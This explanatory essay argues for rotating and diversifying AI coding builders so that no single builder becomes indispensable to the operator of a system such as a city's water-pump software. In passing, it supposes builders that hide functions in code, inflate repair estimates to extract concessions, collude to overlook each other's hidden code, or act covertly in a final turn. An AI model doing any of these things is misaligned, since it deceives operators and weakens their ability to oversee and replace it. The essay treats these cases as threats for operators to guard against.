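# Rotating and diversifying AI builders so that none becomes indispensable

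## How an AI that builds a system can keep power over it

An AI builder is an AI model, together with the software that lets it act on a computer, that writes or maintains a system for someone else. The operator is the people or organisation that own the system and must be able to run it, and the vendor is the company that supplies the builder. An operator that relies on one builder to both write and maintain a system may find after some years that nobody else can keep it running. The builder then has power over the operator, because it is hard for the operator to correct, restrict or switch off something it cannot do without. One proposed remedy is to divide the work among several builders that use different models or come from different vendors, so that the operator could lose any one of them and carry on.

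### What AI builders do now

Early chatbots wrote short pieces of code, which engineers copied into programs by hand. Current AI builders run, test and repair the code themselves, and they pass parts of the job to other AI agents. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

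Both companies sell AI and have a strong incentive to use it heavily, so the share at an ordinary operator is probably lower. Nobody has measured the share across the whole industry. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. According to EconoTimes, they estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted with 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

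The jobs have become longer too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI evaluator METR, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. This length was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

Much of this work is maintenance, which matters more here than writing the system because the operator keeps needing it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company says this is partly because people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar material in their heads at once. That is a good reason to give such work to an AI builder, but also a reason to expect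 that no person will know exactly what the builder did.

### Power during the task and power after it

Suppose a city has an AI builder write the control software for its water pumps. The software has four components. A demand forecast estimates how much water the city will use over the coming hours, and a pump schedule uses the forecast to decide which pumps run and when. Alarms warn the staff if a pressure or tank level leaves its safe range. An operator screen shows the staff the state of the network and lets them overrule the schedule. Together, the four components are worth 100 units a year to the city, counting all benefits, such as cheaper electricity and avoided shortages. Only the proportions matter in this example.

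While the builder works, the city gives it the pump logs, the map of the pipes and perhaps the live controls. The builder's exercised power is what it can do with these on the city's behalf. This power can be very great and still end with the job, when the city cancels the builder's passwords. Retained power is the influence the builder still has over the city or its software after that. Suppose the city opens a new reservoir two years later and has to change the pump schedule. If only the original builder can change it safely, the city must call that builder back on whatever terms apply, and will hesitate to stop using it even if it has behaved badly in the meantime.

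A builder can have much of one kind of power and little of the other. One builder might have full control of the pumps for a night, to move them to new hardware, and leave a clear record that any competent successor could use. Another might never touch a live pump but write a schedule so tangled that nobody else dares to edit it. Dividing work among builders is meant to limit retained power. It does little about exercised power, because a builder with access to the live controls can flood a street even if the city has three others ready to replace it. The city needs other protections against that danger, such as limits on access and people or programs that watch the work as it happens.

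An AI that builds a system can keep power over it in four ways. It may have knowledge that nobody else has, such as why the schedule never runs two particular pumps together. It may still have access, because the city left an account open or because the software has to call the builder's model every hour to run. It may have left hidden functions in the code that do things the operator did not ask for and does not know about. Finally, the city's staff may rely on the builder so much that they can no longer do the work, or check it, themselves.

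Software companies already provide some evidence about knowledge and habit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers produced more code, but the amount of finished software did not increase as much. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, where someone reads a change before it is added to the software. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments.

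Review is one of the main ways an operator's staff learn what is in their own system. Slow reviews and long comments mean that people are still reading the code, but they also give a firm a strong reason to let AI do the reading as well as the writing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for defects before it can go in, and the company calculates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The checks are useful, but staff do not learn what is in the code just because an automated reviewer has read it. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months, and another remark the company quotes describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". A few remarks selected by the company cannot show how common this experience is. It is still striking among people who build software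 for a living, since a water department would start with far less expertise.

Good code makes a builder easier to replace, because other engineers can learn much of what they need by reading it. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by the following spring, judged partly by whether another engineer could understand it and build on it. If that holds elsewhere, the knowledge that only a builder has may shrink as builders improve. But the amount of code to read is also growing, and a city can fail to understand its software simply because there is so much of it.

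### The model and its vendor

Both a model and its vendor can keep power over a system the model built, and their interests may differ. A vendor can raise its prices, change its terms of use, retire a model or go bankrupt. A model would exercise its own power by using its knowledge and access, possibly against the wishes of both the vendor and the operator. Most real cases so far involve vendors.

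The best-known example is the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the company wanted contract terms barring certain uses of its models connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being able to use the software for all lawful purposes. When talks broke down, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and began moving its classified systems to other vendors' models, although Anthropic's models were by then deeply embedded in the military's systems and those of its contractors. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said that, regardless of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". He was concerned about quality, because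 that model might have fallen behind its rivals, but his remedy of keeping several models in use is close to the proposal discussed here.

The same episode shows why it matters which party an operator replaces. The military directs many of its targeting operations through a platform called the Maven Smart System, which includes language models from several AI companies. In the opinion piece *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) point out that public money paid for the platform's development, yet the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. They argue that a military which mostly rents its AI has little capacity to control or oversee it. By September 2026, Vincent reports, Michael was saying that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months before. The department had changed the model, but Palantir still owned the platform. A city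 could make the opposite mistake by buying the same model through two resellers, because it would still depend on a single builder despite having two contracts.

In this case, people at a company set terms and people in a government department refused them. No AI system did anything to keep its place. This is therefore good evidence that vendors acquire power over operators and that operators notice late, but it is not evidence of what a model would do with power of its own.

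### Dependence that nobody planned

A builder can become hard to replace without trying to. Suppose the city's senior pump engineer retires. The AI builder already does most of that engineer's work, so the city leaves the post empty to save the salary. Younger staff don't learn the pump schedule because they see no career in it. Each decision makes sense at the time, but after ten years nobody on staff can explain what the schedule does.

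Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument for whole societies. They hold that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without people's labour and thought. As AI takes over that labour, people lose influence, even if AI systems make no coordinated attempt to gain power. Two of the mechanisms they describe apply to the pump room. The first is competitive pressure, in which firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that hand over more control. The second is what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which can be well before it does. Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with reasoning and do not measure how fast any of this happens. A water department also has fewer competitors than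 a software firm, but pressure on its budget can still lead it to hand over more control.

If they are right, checking a model's intentions is not enough, because a model with good intentions can leave an operator just as dependent. This favours dividing the work among several builders, which an operator can do without first settling what any of them is aiming at. But a city that replaces one AI builder with five can dismiss any of the five and still be as dependent on AI builders in general as it was before. To reduce that wider dependence, the city would need people who can still run the pumps, or at least understand the software that runs them.

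### The proposal and its four premises

The proposal is to give successive components, or periods of maintenance, to different AI builders. The city might have one builder write the demand forecast and another write the pump schedule, or have a new builder maintain all four components every year.

Rotating and diversifying AI builders has two precedents outside AI. In N-version programming, a technique for software that must not fail, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side and the system uses the majority output, so the other versions can outvote a faulty one. In second sourcing, a procurement practice, a buyer keeps at least two suppliers able to deliver the same item, often at some extra cost, so that no supplier can dictate terms. An operator with an AI builder has reason to worry about both the mistakes that N-version programming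 protects against and the leverage that second sourcing protects against.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of a single agent with its own aims. Drexler argued that this arrangement would allow competition and let systems check one another, and that collusion among them would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

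The argument for the proposal is that each builder keeps less power over the system if the operator divides the work among varied, rotating builders. This argument depends on four premises.

1. **A replaceable builder has less power.** If the city can bring in another builder cheaply, it loses little when the present one fails or when the vendor withdraws it. How much power remains should then depend on how many of the 100 units a year the city would lose with that builder gone, and on what it would spend to get them back.

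2. **Sharing out the work makes builders replaceable.** A builder that has maintained the pump schedule before can presumably do so again. But four builders with one component each could also leave the city with four that it cannot lose, since a forecast without a schedule moves no water.

3. **Builders differ enough for one to stand in for another.** The city needs builders that are alike in skill and unlike in their failures. A second builder that makes the same mistakes as the first is no reserve when the first goes wrong, and one that runs on the same underlying model may disappear along with it.

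4. **Builders will not act together against the operator.** Two builders that each overlooked the other's hidden functions, or that both left their work unexplained, would put the city back where it was with one, at a higher price.

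## What makes a builder indispensable

Before the city hires its first AI builder, many builders could do the job on similar terms. A year later, the one it hired has learned why the schedule never runs two particular pumps together, and the city's staff have arranged their work around its software. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) describes how competition among many bidders becomes exchange between a few parties once they have made investments that are worth much less elsewhere. Some of these investments, such as learning by doing, build up only while the contract runs.

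If a buyer has spent money that pays off only with one supplier, the supplier can demand better terms, because the buyer would waste that money by leaving. A buyer can do the same to a supplier whose spending pays off only with that buyer. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the problem with a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher at a rent of $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would be worth only $1,000 a day if the owner moved it elsewhere. With no other customer in reach, the publisher could force the rent down to about $2,500 before the owner did better by taking the press away. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, the first can force the rent down only to that amount, taking at most $2,000 a day from the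 owner. The owner can also demand a higher rent from the publisher, who loses heavily if the newspaper does not come out, and this is the risk the city faces from its builder.

A contract gives only partial protection. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. The promise protected Fisher, which had to invest in specialised metal-stamping machines. Then demand for closed cars rose sharply, and by 1924, according to Klein and colleagues, General Motors found the price and other terms intolerable. It bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Other economists have since disputed that Fisher exploited the contract. Even so, it is hard to write terms for events nobody foresees, and much of software maintenance consists of responding to such events.

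The prospect of future business also restrains a supplier, as long as that business is worth more than the supplier could gain by cheating once. Klein and colleagues point out that this restraint fails when both sides know which period will be the last, because the supplier then has no further business to lose. Rotation on a fixed timetable creates this problem by giving every builder a known last period. A vendor still has its reputation with other customers to protect, but it is much less clear what would restrain a model in its final month. The city could keep some of the incentive by letting good builders come back.

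The wider theory's basic prediction is that firms tend to bring work in-house when it depends on specialised investments. By 2006 economists had run more than 800 tests of the theory, and Williamson reports that the results broadly support it. The tests therefore suggest that firms take the danger seriously, but they provide little evidence of how much a supplier could extract.

### An exact definition

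Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, give "indispensable" a formal meaning. They consider groups of people who control various assets and who can each invest in their own skills. A person *i* is indispensable to an asset *a* if, in any group without *i*, having the asset adds nothing to what the members gain from further investment. In symbols:

vʲ(S, A) = vʲ(S, A without *a*), for every member *j* of every group S that does not include *i*

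Here A is any set of assets that contains *a*, and vʲ(S, A) is the extra value that group S gets from those assets when *j* invests a little more.

Suppose the city could train its engineers to plan pumping around cheap night-time electricity, but only the builder can change the pump schedule. Without the builder, having the schedule adds nothing to the value of the training. The builder is therefore indispensable to the schedule, even though the pumps run as before. This sense of "indispensable" suits software well, because a program can keep working for years after the last person who could change it has left.

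The definition is less useful for measuring how dependent the city is. Hart and Moore call a person dispensable if the others would lose only a fixed sum, L, by hiring a less skilled replacement. But L could be 1 of the city's 100 units or 95 of them, and a city that would lose 95 is in serious trouble even if its builder is formally dispensable. The first premise depends on the size of the loss. For practical purposes, a builder is indispensable if the system would lose most or all of its value to the operator without that builder.

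Hart and Moore mainly study ownership, which they treat as the right to exclude others from an asset. A city that owns its pump software can dismiss the builder and keep the software. An operator that rents a platform, as the US military rents Maven from Palantir, loses the platform if it stops working with the owner. But ownership does not help much if the software is useless without the builder. Hart and Moore find that when every party is indispensable to every asset, it makes no difference who owns what.

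To encourage investment, they also advise giving an asset to whoever is indispensable to it, since everyone has to reach agreement with that party anyway. Following this advice for the pumps could give an AI builder legal control on top of the practical control it already has. The city would do better to keep the software and make the builder dispensable.

### Dividing the 100 units

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is one way to measure each party's power. It is the value a party adds when it joins those already in the group, averaged over every order in which the parties could join.

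Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, measures power in a parliament of 100 seats where 51 votes pass a law. Two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have one seat each. The party with 5 seats has exactly as much power as each of the large ones, because any two of those three parties make a majority. The single-seat parties have no power, because their votes never turn a losing coalition into a majority. A builder with a small component could likewise have as much power as one with a large component, if the city needs both.

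To apply this to the city, suppose that the 100 units a year are what remains after it pays a builder's ordinary costs, and that nobody on its staff can maintain the software. A builder's share of the 100 then measures its power. A vendor might take that share as a higher price, while a model might take it as concessions, such as access that the city would like to withdraw but is afraid to.

With one builder, the city and the builder can arrive in two orders. Whichever arrives second completes the pair and adds 100, so each averages 50.

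If a second builder can also maintain everything, the three parties can arrive in six orders. The city adds the 100 units whenever at least one builder arrives before it, which happens in four of the six orders, so its share is 66.7. Each builder adds the 100 units only if it arrives after the city and before the other builder, which happens in one of the six orders, so its share is 16.7. The same method gives the shares for other arrangements.

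| Arrangement | City's share | Each builder's share |
|---|---|---|
| One builder maintains all four components | 50 | 50 |
| Two builders, each able to maintain all four | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| Four builders, each able to maintain all four | 80 | 5 |
| Four builders with one component each, all four essential | 20 | 20 |
| Four builders with one component each, each component worth 25 on its own | 50 | 12.5 |
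| Four builders, each able to maintain its own component and the next builder's, all four essential | 46.7 | 13.3 |

Substitutes help the city, and the first one helps most. A second full substitute would raise the city's share from 66.7 to 75, and a third would raise it to 80.

Giving each of the four builders one essential component makes the city much worse off than it was with a single builder. The software is worth nothing until all five parties take part, so whoever joins last adds the whole 100 units. Each party is last one time in five, so its share is 20. Each builder has less power than a sole builder would, which may reassure someone who mainly fears a single dominant AI. But the four builders together now have 80 units, where a single builder had 50, and any of them can still deprive the city of all 100 by withdrawing.

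This does not depend much on using the Shapley value. Hart and Moore note that in simple cases like this one, a party's share of a fixed sum only has to shrink as more people have to agree. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 to learn a style of cooking that a rich customer values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer to agree and can expect a third of the gain. That is 80, less than the 100 spent, so the chef does not learn it. If the customer owns the yacht and can easily replace the skipper, the chef needs only the customer to agree and can expect half, or 120, so the chef learns it.

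The city would also have less reason to invest. Suppose it could spend 10 units on an improvement that adds 30 to the value of the software. With one essential builder, it keeps half the gain, 15, and makes the improvement. With four, it keeps only a fifth, 6, which is less than it would spend, so it doesn't. The table leaves out this kind of loss because it only shows how existing value is divided.

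If each component is worth 25 units on its own, the city splits those 25 units with the component's builder and still ends up with 50 in total, as before. Real software lies between these cases. For example, the alarms would be useful without the forecast, but the forecast is of little use without the schedule.

In the last row, the city has the same four builders, but each has also learned a neighbour's component, so the city can lose any one of them and still have someone for every part. The city's share more than doubles, from 20 to 46.7. Dividing the work reduces the builders' power over the city only if somebody else can also do each part.

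### When two builders compete on price

A share of 16.7 may look high for a builder the city could do without. If two builders can each maintain everything, and each would accept a small profit rather than lose the job, they will undercut each other until neither earns more than its costs, and the city will keep all 100 units.

Game theorists reach the same result with the core, the set of divisions that no group of parties could improve on by making its own deal. Suppose the city gets 90 units and builder A gets 10. The city and builder B could leave A out and split the 100 as 95 and 5, and both would gain. A similar deal would improve on any division that leaves something for either builder.

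The core and the Shapley value differ because the core assumes that everyone is available and free to strike any deal, while the Shapley value also counts the case in which the city has met only one builder so far. In that case, the builder is worth the full 100. Serrano describes bargaining procedures that lead to each result. In one that leads to the core, anyone can make an offer to any group at any time. In one that leads to the Shapley value, a party picked at random makes an offer, and if someone refuses it, the party that made it may have to leave for good. A rival can therefore disappear, which makes the remaining builder valuable.

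Liggett, Lippman and Rumelt (2005), in *The Asymptotic Shapley Value for a Simple Market Game*, prefer the Shapley value to the core because the core can change abruptly. If a million sellers with one item each face a million and one buyers, the sellers get all the gains from trade in the core, but adding two more sellers leaves them with nothing. Liggett and colleagues consider this a preposterous prediction about bargaining, and show that the Shapley value changes gradually.

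It seems reasonable to treat the two results as the ends of a range, so that two full substitutes would together take between 0 and 33.3 units. Their total should be close to zero if both keep their knowledge of the software up to date and both want the work. It should be higher if one of them might drop out, and if the two act as one party, the city is back to 50. Competition between substitutes does not protect the city where four builders each have an essential component. The city cannot leave any of them out, so the core contains every possible division of the 100 units, including those that leave the city with nothing.

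### The limit that switching cost sets

A city usually loses something by replacing a builder. Suppose the loss, counting money, staff time and interrupted service, is 20 units, so the city has 100 with the incumbent and would have 80 with the replacement. The incumbent can extract at most 20, because the city would do better to switch than to give up more. The same reasoning applies to an oil pipeline in Klein and colleagues' paper, where the cost of building a parallel line helps to limit what the owner can take from the wells and refineries that depend on it.

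The limit of 20 holds only if the replacement is available at an ordinary price. The Shapley value gives the incumbent slightly more, 23.3, because it averages in cases where the replacement has not yet arrived. If the city let the incumbent go before agreeing terms with the only other builder, that builder would be the sole supplier and could take half of the remaining 80, leaving the city with only 40. An incumbent that foresaw this could demand up to 60 to stay. The city can avoid this by fixing the replacement's terms in advance or by keeping a third builder in reserve.

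The city pays to switch only once, but the incumbent can make a new demand every year. If the city compared each demand separately with the 20-unit cost of switching, it might pay 20 units year after year. It would do better to switch as soon as it expected future demands to total more than 20 units.

An operator can also lower the cost of switching builders when it orders the software. Williamson notes that a buyer can have a product redesigned to depend less on specialised investments, though this usually reduces performance. For example, a plainer pump schedule might save less electricity, making the software worth 95 units a year instead of 100, but let another builder take over for 5 units instead of 20. If the incumbent demanded as much as it could, the city would keep 90 units with the plain schedule and 80 with the elaborate one. If the incumbent never demanded anything, the city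 would be 5 units worse off with the plain schedule.

### Some hard cases

**The city may be able to replace a builder in a year but not in a day.** Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not. A book publisher can wait and use a press anywhere in the country. But a newspaper has to print on schedule, so a press owner's threat to remove the press carries weight even if a court would eventually forbid it. A builder can have the same kind of hold over the city until its replacement has learned the job.

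The switching cost therefore has to include what the city loses in the meantime. If the software's benefits came evenly through the year, three months without it would lose the city 25 units, more than the 20 in the earlier example. But the benefits vary by season, and a week's failure during a heatwave could do more harm than months of failure in winter. Unlike a printing press, software can keep running after the builder has gone, so the city is in trouble only if something has to change before the replacement is ready. Software that has to call the builder's model every hour does not have this advantage.

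A builder can be the best available without being indispensable. Suppose the best builder gives the city 100 units of value a year, the next best gives 90, and switching has no other cost. The best builder can extract up to 10 units a year, which is what its extra quality is worth. It is dispensable in Hart and Moore's sense, and the city has little reason to worry about it. But the gap could widen. If the software became so complex that only one vendor's models could maintain it, the best builder would become indispensable even if its code was clear and fully documented.

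A builder that wants nothing would never claim its 50 units, and the city would keep all 100. Williamson thinks most people behave rather like this most of the time, doing what they said they would do without calculating whether it benefits them. He attributes the trouble to exceptions, when the stakes are high and something happens that the contract did not cover. A builder's good behaviour in ordinary maintenance is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in a crisis.

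Even if the model wants nothing, its vendor may want more, and the model can also fail. The Shapley value describes a builder's position regardless of its intentions. No operator today can be certain of both the model and the vendor, but one that could would need substitutes only as insurance against breakdowns and might reasonably buy fewer of them.

### Builders that do not bargain

These calculations all describe parties that make demands and respond to offers. Vendors do this, as Anthropic did when it argued with the Pentagon over contract terms. A model acting covertly against the city's wishes doesn't need to make demands, and it may get more if the city never learns there is anything to negotiate.

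The older economics offers a partial answer to this objection. In Klein and colleagues' example, the press owner can disguise a demand by claiming that the press has broken down or that maintenance has become unusually expensive, and the publisher will struggle to prove the deception. An AI builder could similarly say that a three-day repair will take three weeks. With a second builder available, the city can ask for another estimate. Substitutes can therefore limit disguised demands as well as open ones, provided the city can compare the two estimates and the second builder is honest.

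A function hidden in the code is harder to deal with, because the builder that left it there is not asking for anything. The figures above limit what a builder can achieve by refusing to work or withdrawing, but not the damage a hidden function could do. If the city would lose 20 units when a builder withdrew, the builder cannot win a concession worth more than 20 units by threatening to withdraw, whatever its hidden aims. The first premise is sound for power that comes from being needed, but a builder that the city could easily replace may still have power through hidden code that the city has not noticed.

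Replaceability does make it easier to act on a suspicion. Suppose the city suspects its builder has hidden something that would eventually cause a loss of 200 units, which dismissing the builder now would prevent. If the city would lose 20 units by dismissing the builder, dismissal is worth it once the city thinks the suspicion is more than 10% likely to be right. If it would lose all 100 units, it should wait until the likelihood passes 50%, and by then it may be too late to prevent the larger loss.

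## Three ways to share work among AI builders

Suppose the city hires four builders, A, B, C and D, which run on unrelated models from different vendors. It can divide the work among them in three basic ways, which leave it in very different positions after a year.

### Who can maintain what after a year

In rotation, builders take turns maintaining the same system. A maintains all four components of the pump software from January to March, B takes over in April, C in July and D in October. By the end of December every builder has maintained all four components, so the city could dismiss D and call back any of the others.

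An engineer who leaves takes years of memory along, but a language model normally learns nothing permanent from a job, and a fresh copy starts with only the files that someone gives it. A's knowledge of the pumps in December is therefore mostly in notes and logs. Any competent builder can use these if the city has them, but if only A's vendor does, they only speed up A's own return. The main benefit of rotation may be that it makes the city test three times a year whether its code and documents are enough for a newcomer.

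In split assignment, each builder keeps one component all year. A has the forecast, B the schedule, C the alarms and D the operator screen. The city needs B as soon as the schedule has to change, and it cannot go long without A, because the schedule depends on the forecast. It might manage for a while without C or D if the staff watched the gauges themselves. The Shapley values showed that four essential builders leave the city worse off than one. However, split assignment limits exercised power. B, for example, has no access to the alarms, so it cannot silence them to hide a fault in the schedule.

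With parallel versions, several builders each write the same complete component from one specification. Suppose A, B and C each write a pump schedule, while D maintains the other three components. In December the city could lose A, B or C and still have two complete schedules, each with its own builder, but losing D would leave the other three components without a builder. To have three versions of all four components, the city would have to pay for 12 programs and make every change three times.

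N-version programming also takes a majority vote among the versions. Voting suits the alarms, which either sound or stay silent. It suits the schedule less well, because three good schedules may each run different pumps, leaving no majority to follow. The city could instead run one schedule and keep the others up to date as spares. Its builders would then be replaceable, but it would have no protection from a fault in the version it was running.

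A fourth possibility combines rotation with split assignment. Each builder has one component and moves to the next every quarter. This takes 12 handovers of a single component in the year, the same as moving all four components three times. If one builder disappears, the other three are already at work on the system. But the city has to coordinate four builders all year, whereas plain rotation needs only one at a time.

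| Arrangement | Who can maintain what in December | Builders the city cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Every builder has maintained everything, D most recently | None, if the handovers worked |
| Split assignment | Each builder can maintain one component | Any whose component is essential |
| Parallel versions of the schedule only | A, B and C can each maintain their own schedule, and D the rest | D |
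| Split assignment with quarterly moves | Every builder has maintained every component | None, if the handovers worked |

The second premise, that sharing out the work makes builders replaceable, therefore holds for rotation and for any component with parallel versions. It fails for split assignment, which most people would probably try first because it looks like an ordinary division of labour.

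### Taking over another builder's code

A builder's ability to maintain a component also depends on the quality of the code it inherits, but the table treats a builder as simply able or unable. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took tasks from real software projects and emptied out some of the existing functions. They had an AI agent fill them in again and checked that its code passed the same tests as the human original. The agent then did a further task twice, once building on its own code and once on the human code. It usually did worse when building on its own code, by up to 13.1 percentage points, although in a few cases it did as well or better.

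The successor's job may also be harder after some builders than after others. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 proposed code changes, most of them by five commercial AI agents and the rest by people working on the same projects. On several measures of quality and later upkeep, the agents differed more from one another than from the people. The city might find that B can take over from A in a day but needs a week to take over from C, and it can only learn this by trying both handovers.

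### One handover, step by step

Suppose A's turn is ending and B is about to take over all four components. The city could proceed as follows.

1. The city fixes the specification and the tests, so that neither builder can change the standard during the handover. The rule that two particular pumps must never run together belongs in the specification, with the reason if anyone knows it.

2. The city withdraws A's access. It cancels A's passwords and keys, and blocks any calls from the software to A's model. It does this first on a copy of the software connected to simulated pumps. If the copy stops working, the city has found a dependence it did not know about.

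3. The city gives B the code and the documents, and nothing else. B cannot put questions to A.

4. Somebody who has worked with neither builder plants a fault in the copy, and B has to repair it within a time limit. For example, the rule that keeps the two pumps apart might fail on the night the clocks change. The limit should match how long the city could wait in a bad week, perhaps 48 hours. B passes if the fault is gone and the software still passes every test, including some that B has not seen.

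5. The city records how long B took and everything B could not work out. Each open question is something that A may have known and nobody wrote down. The city should keep A under contract until A has answered these questions in writing, and then add the answers to the documents.

In the closest experiment to this drill, KC and Budathoki (2026, *Handoff Debt*) interrupted an AI agent partway through repairing a program, froze the files, and had another agent finish the job. Some successors received only the files. Others also received the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note. Any of these records reduced the median number of steps the successor took, by 20% to 59%. They had less effect on whether it succeeded. The full log raised the success rate by 6 to 15 percentage points, but written notes made a statistically clear difference for only one of the three successor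 models.

Successors that had only the files needed the most steps when they took over after the first agent had seen a test fail and begun to respond. The files did not show what that agent had tested or why it had made its latest change. The city's documents should therefore include failed attempts, which both people and machines tend to leave out. KC and Budathoki's structured note has fields for the files changed, the test evidence, what remains uncertain, what might have to be undone, and what the successor should verify. They also told successors to check the notes against the code, which is sensible when the notes were written by the builder the city is replacing.

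These tasks were small, and the interruptions came within a single repair. Nobody has yet published a comparable test in which one builder takes over after another has maintained the code for months, when more of the knowledge could be missing.

### Why a drill is better than a list of vendors

Many organisations prepare for the loss of a supplier by keeping a list of approved alternatives. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) recommends that banks renting computing from cloud companies keep such a list and update it with market reviews. But it also advises them to test the most critical steps of a move periodically, walk their own staff through the tasks, and have someone who did not write the exit plan check that it is feasible. One reason for this caution is that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time and leave neither the bank nor another provider able to resume the service.

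European law has moved in the same direction. The EU's *DORA regulation* (2022), which covers the digital systems of banks and other financial firms, requires "sufficiently tested" exit plans for services that support critical functions. A 2024 EU regulation requires a documented plan for each contract for such services, which must allow for the contract ending unexpectedly.

A vendor gets onto a list because it has done similar work for somebody else, which is weak evidence that it could repair this city's pump schedule using this city's documents. The list also doesn't reflect changes to the software. If A made the schedule more tangled over the summer, the list would stay the same, but B would take longer to repair the planted fault in the drill. The city can use that repair time to estimate its switching cost.

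Contract terms can also fail to pass on what a builder knows. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells US agencies to pay attention to data portability and interoperability to avoid costly dependence on a vendor. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, it recommends that agencies ask for terms on knowledge transfer when they invite bids. Such terms are worth having because they give the city a right to A's knowledge, but A can hand over a thousand pages from which B learns nothing.

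Measuring the code is also no substitute for having the next builder attempt a repair. Patel and colleagues compared cases where the agent failed on its own code but succeeded on the human code with cases where the reverse happened. Standard measures of the original code's complexity did not distinguish the two groups. The clearest sign in the code was a small change in input checks or error handling. A program could therefore score well on every common measure of tidiness and still cause the next builder to fail.

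A single fault is a small sample, however. B might repair the clock error but be unable to redesign the schedule for a new reservoir. A could also write excellent documents for the parts it expects the city to test and neglect the rest. The city should vary the fault, keep the choice of component secret, and sometimes ask for a new feature instead of a repair.

The city can also run the drill without replacing anyone. It could keep A for two years and bring in B for two days each quarter to repair a fault in a copy. This would cost much less than a full handover and still show whether A was becoming hard to replace.

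### How long a turn should last

Frequent handovers take a lot of resources, while long turns let a builder accumulate retained power. We invented the following model and its numbers to illustrate this trade-off.

Let *h* be the cost of one handover and *T* the length of a turn in months. Spread over the turn, the handover costs *h*/*T* a month. Suppose the builder's retained power starts at zero and adds *r* to the city's monthly burden for each month of tenure. It reaches *rT* by the end of the turn, so its average over the turn is *rT*/2. The total average burden per month is

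*h*/*T* + *rT*/2

This is smallest where a slightly longer turn would save exactly as much on handovers as it added in retained power, that is, where *h*/*T*² = *r*/2. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = √(2*h*/*r*)

We can measure the burden in days of staff time, which are separate from the 100 units of the pump example. Suppose a handover takes 40 staff-days, and each month of tenure adds 5 staff-days to what the city would give up each month to escape the builder's hold. Then *T* = √(80/5) = √16 = 4 months. The average burden is 20 staff-days a month, with 10 for handovers and 10 for retained power.

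Small changes in turn length matter little near the best value. Turns of three months give a burden of 20.8 and turns of six months 21.7. The burden is much higher for very short or long turns, at 42.5 for monthly turns and 33.3 for yearly ones. Easier handovers reduce the burden of each one and let the city make them more often. If better documents halved *h* to 20, the best turn would shorten to 2.8 months and the burden would fall to about 14.

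Nobody has measured *r*, and the model assumes that retained power grows steadily, which may be wrong. A builder probably learns most in its first weeks, and its retained power could jump after it redesigns a component. The model also assumes that a handover reduces retained power to zero, although the old builder may have left something behind in the code. It ignores the exercised power added by giving more builders live access, the poorer incentives of a builder in its last month, and the timing of handovers, even though a city should never change builders in a heatwave. Companies that have to change their auditors after a set number of years face much the same trade-off.

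A city can use the model to decide which way to adjust the length of turns. It should lengthen them if handovers are expensive and shorten them if its drills show that the current builder is quickly becoming hard to replace.

### When two builders count as one

Suppose A and B are different brands that run on the same base model. Having both protects the city if one vendor goes bankrupt, but not if the developer withdraws the model. The drill would miss this weakness because B could still pass every test. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, shows that one of them, Aider, comes with settings for more than 350 models, so a brand name may not identify the model inside. The city has to ask each vendor about its model lineage and write the answer into the contract, along with a duty to report any change.

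Switching to a new version of the same model doesn't reduce the vendor's leverage. The new version differs somewhat from the old one, but it may keep any aims or habits that came from training they share. It would be safest to count the two versions as one builder when deciding which builders the city could do without.

In a handover, though, a new version of the same model counts as a newcomer. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model take over coding tasks from a weaker one in the same family, using a pair of Claude models and a pair of GPT models. With the weaker model's full log, the stronger one recovered less than half of the difference in success rate between the two, 47% for Claude and 36% for GPT. With only the edited files, it recovered 64% and 84%. The weaker model's log seems to have misled the stronger one. A city whose vendor upgrades a model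 has therefore gone through a handover and should run the drill again. It might also help to let the new version start from the code and short documents before showing it the old version's full log.

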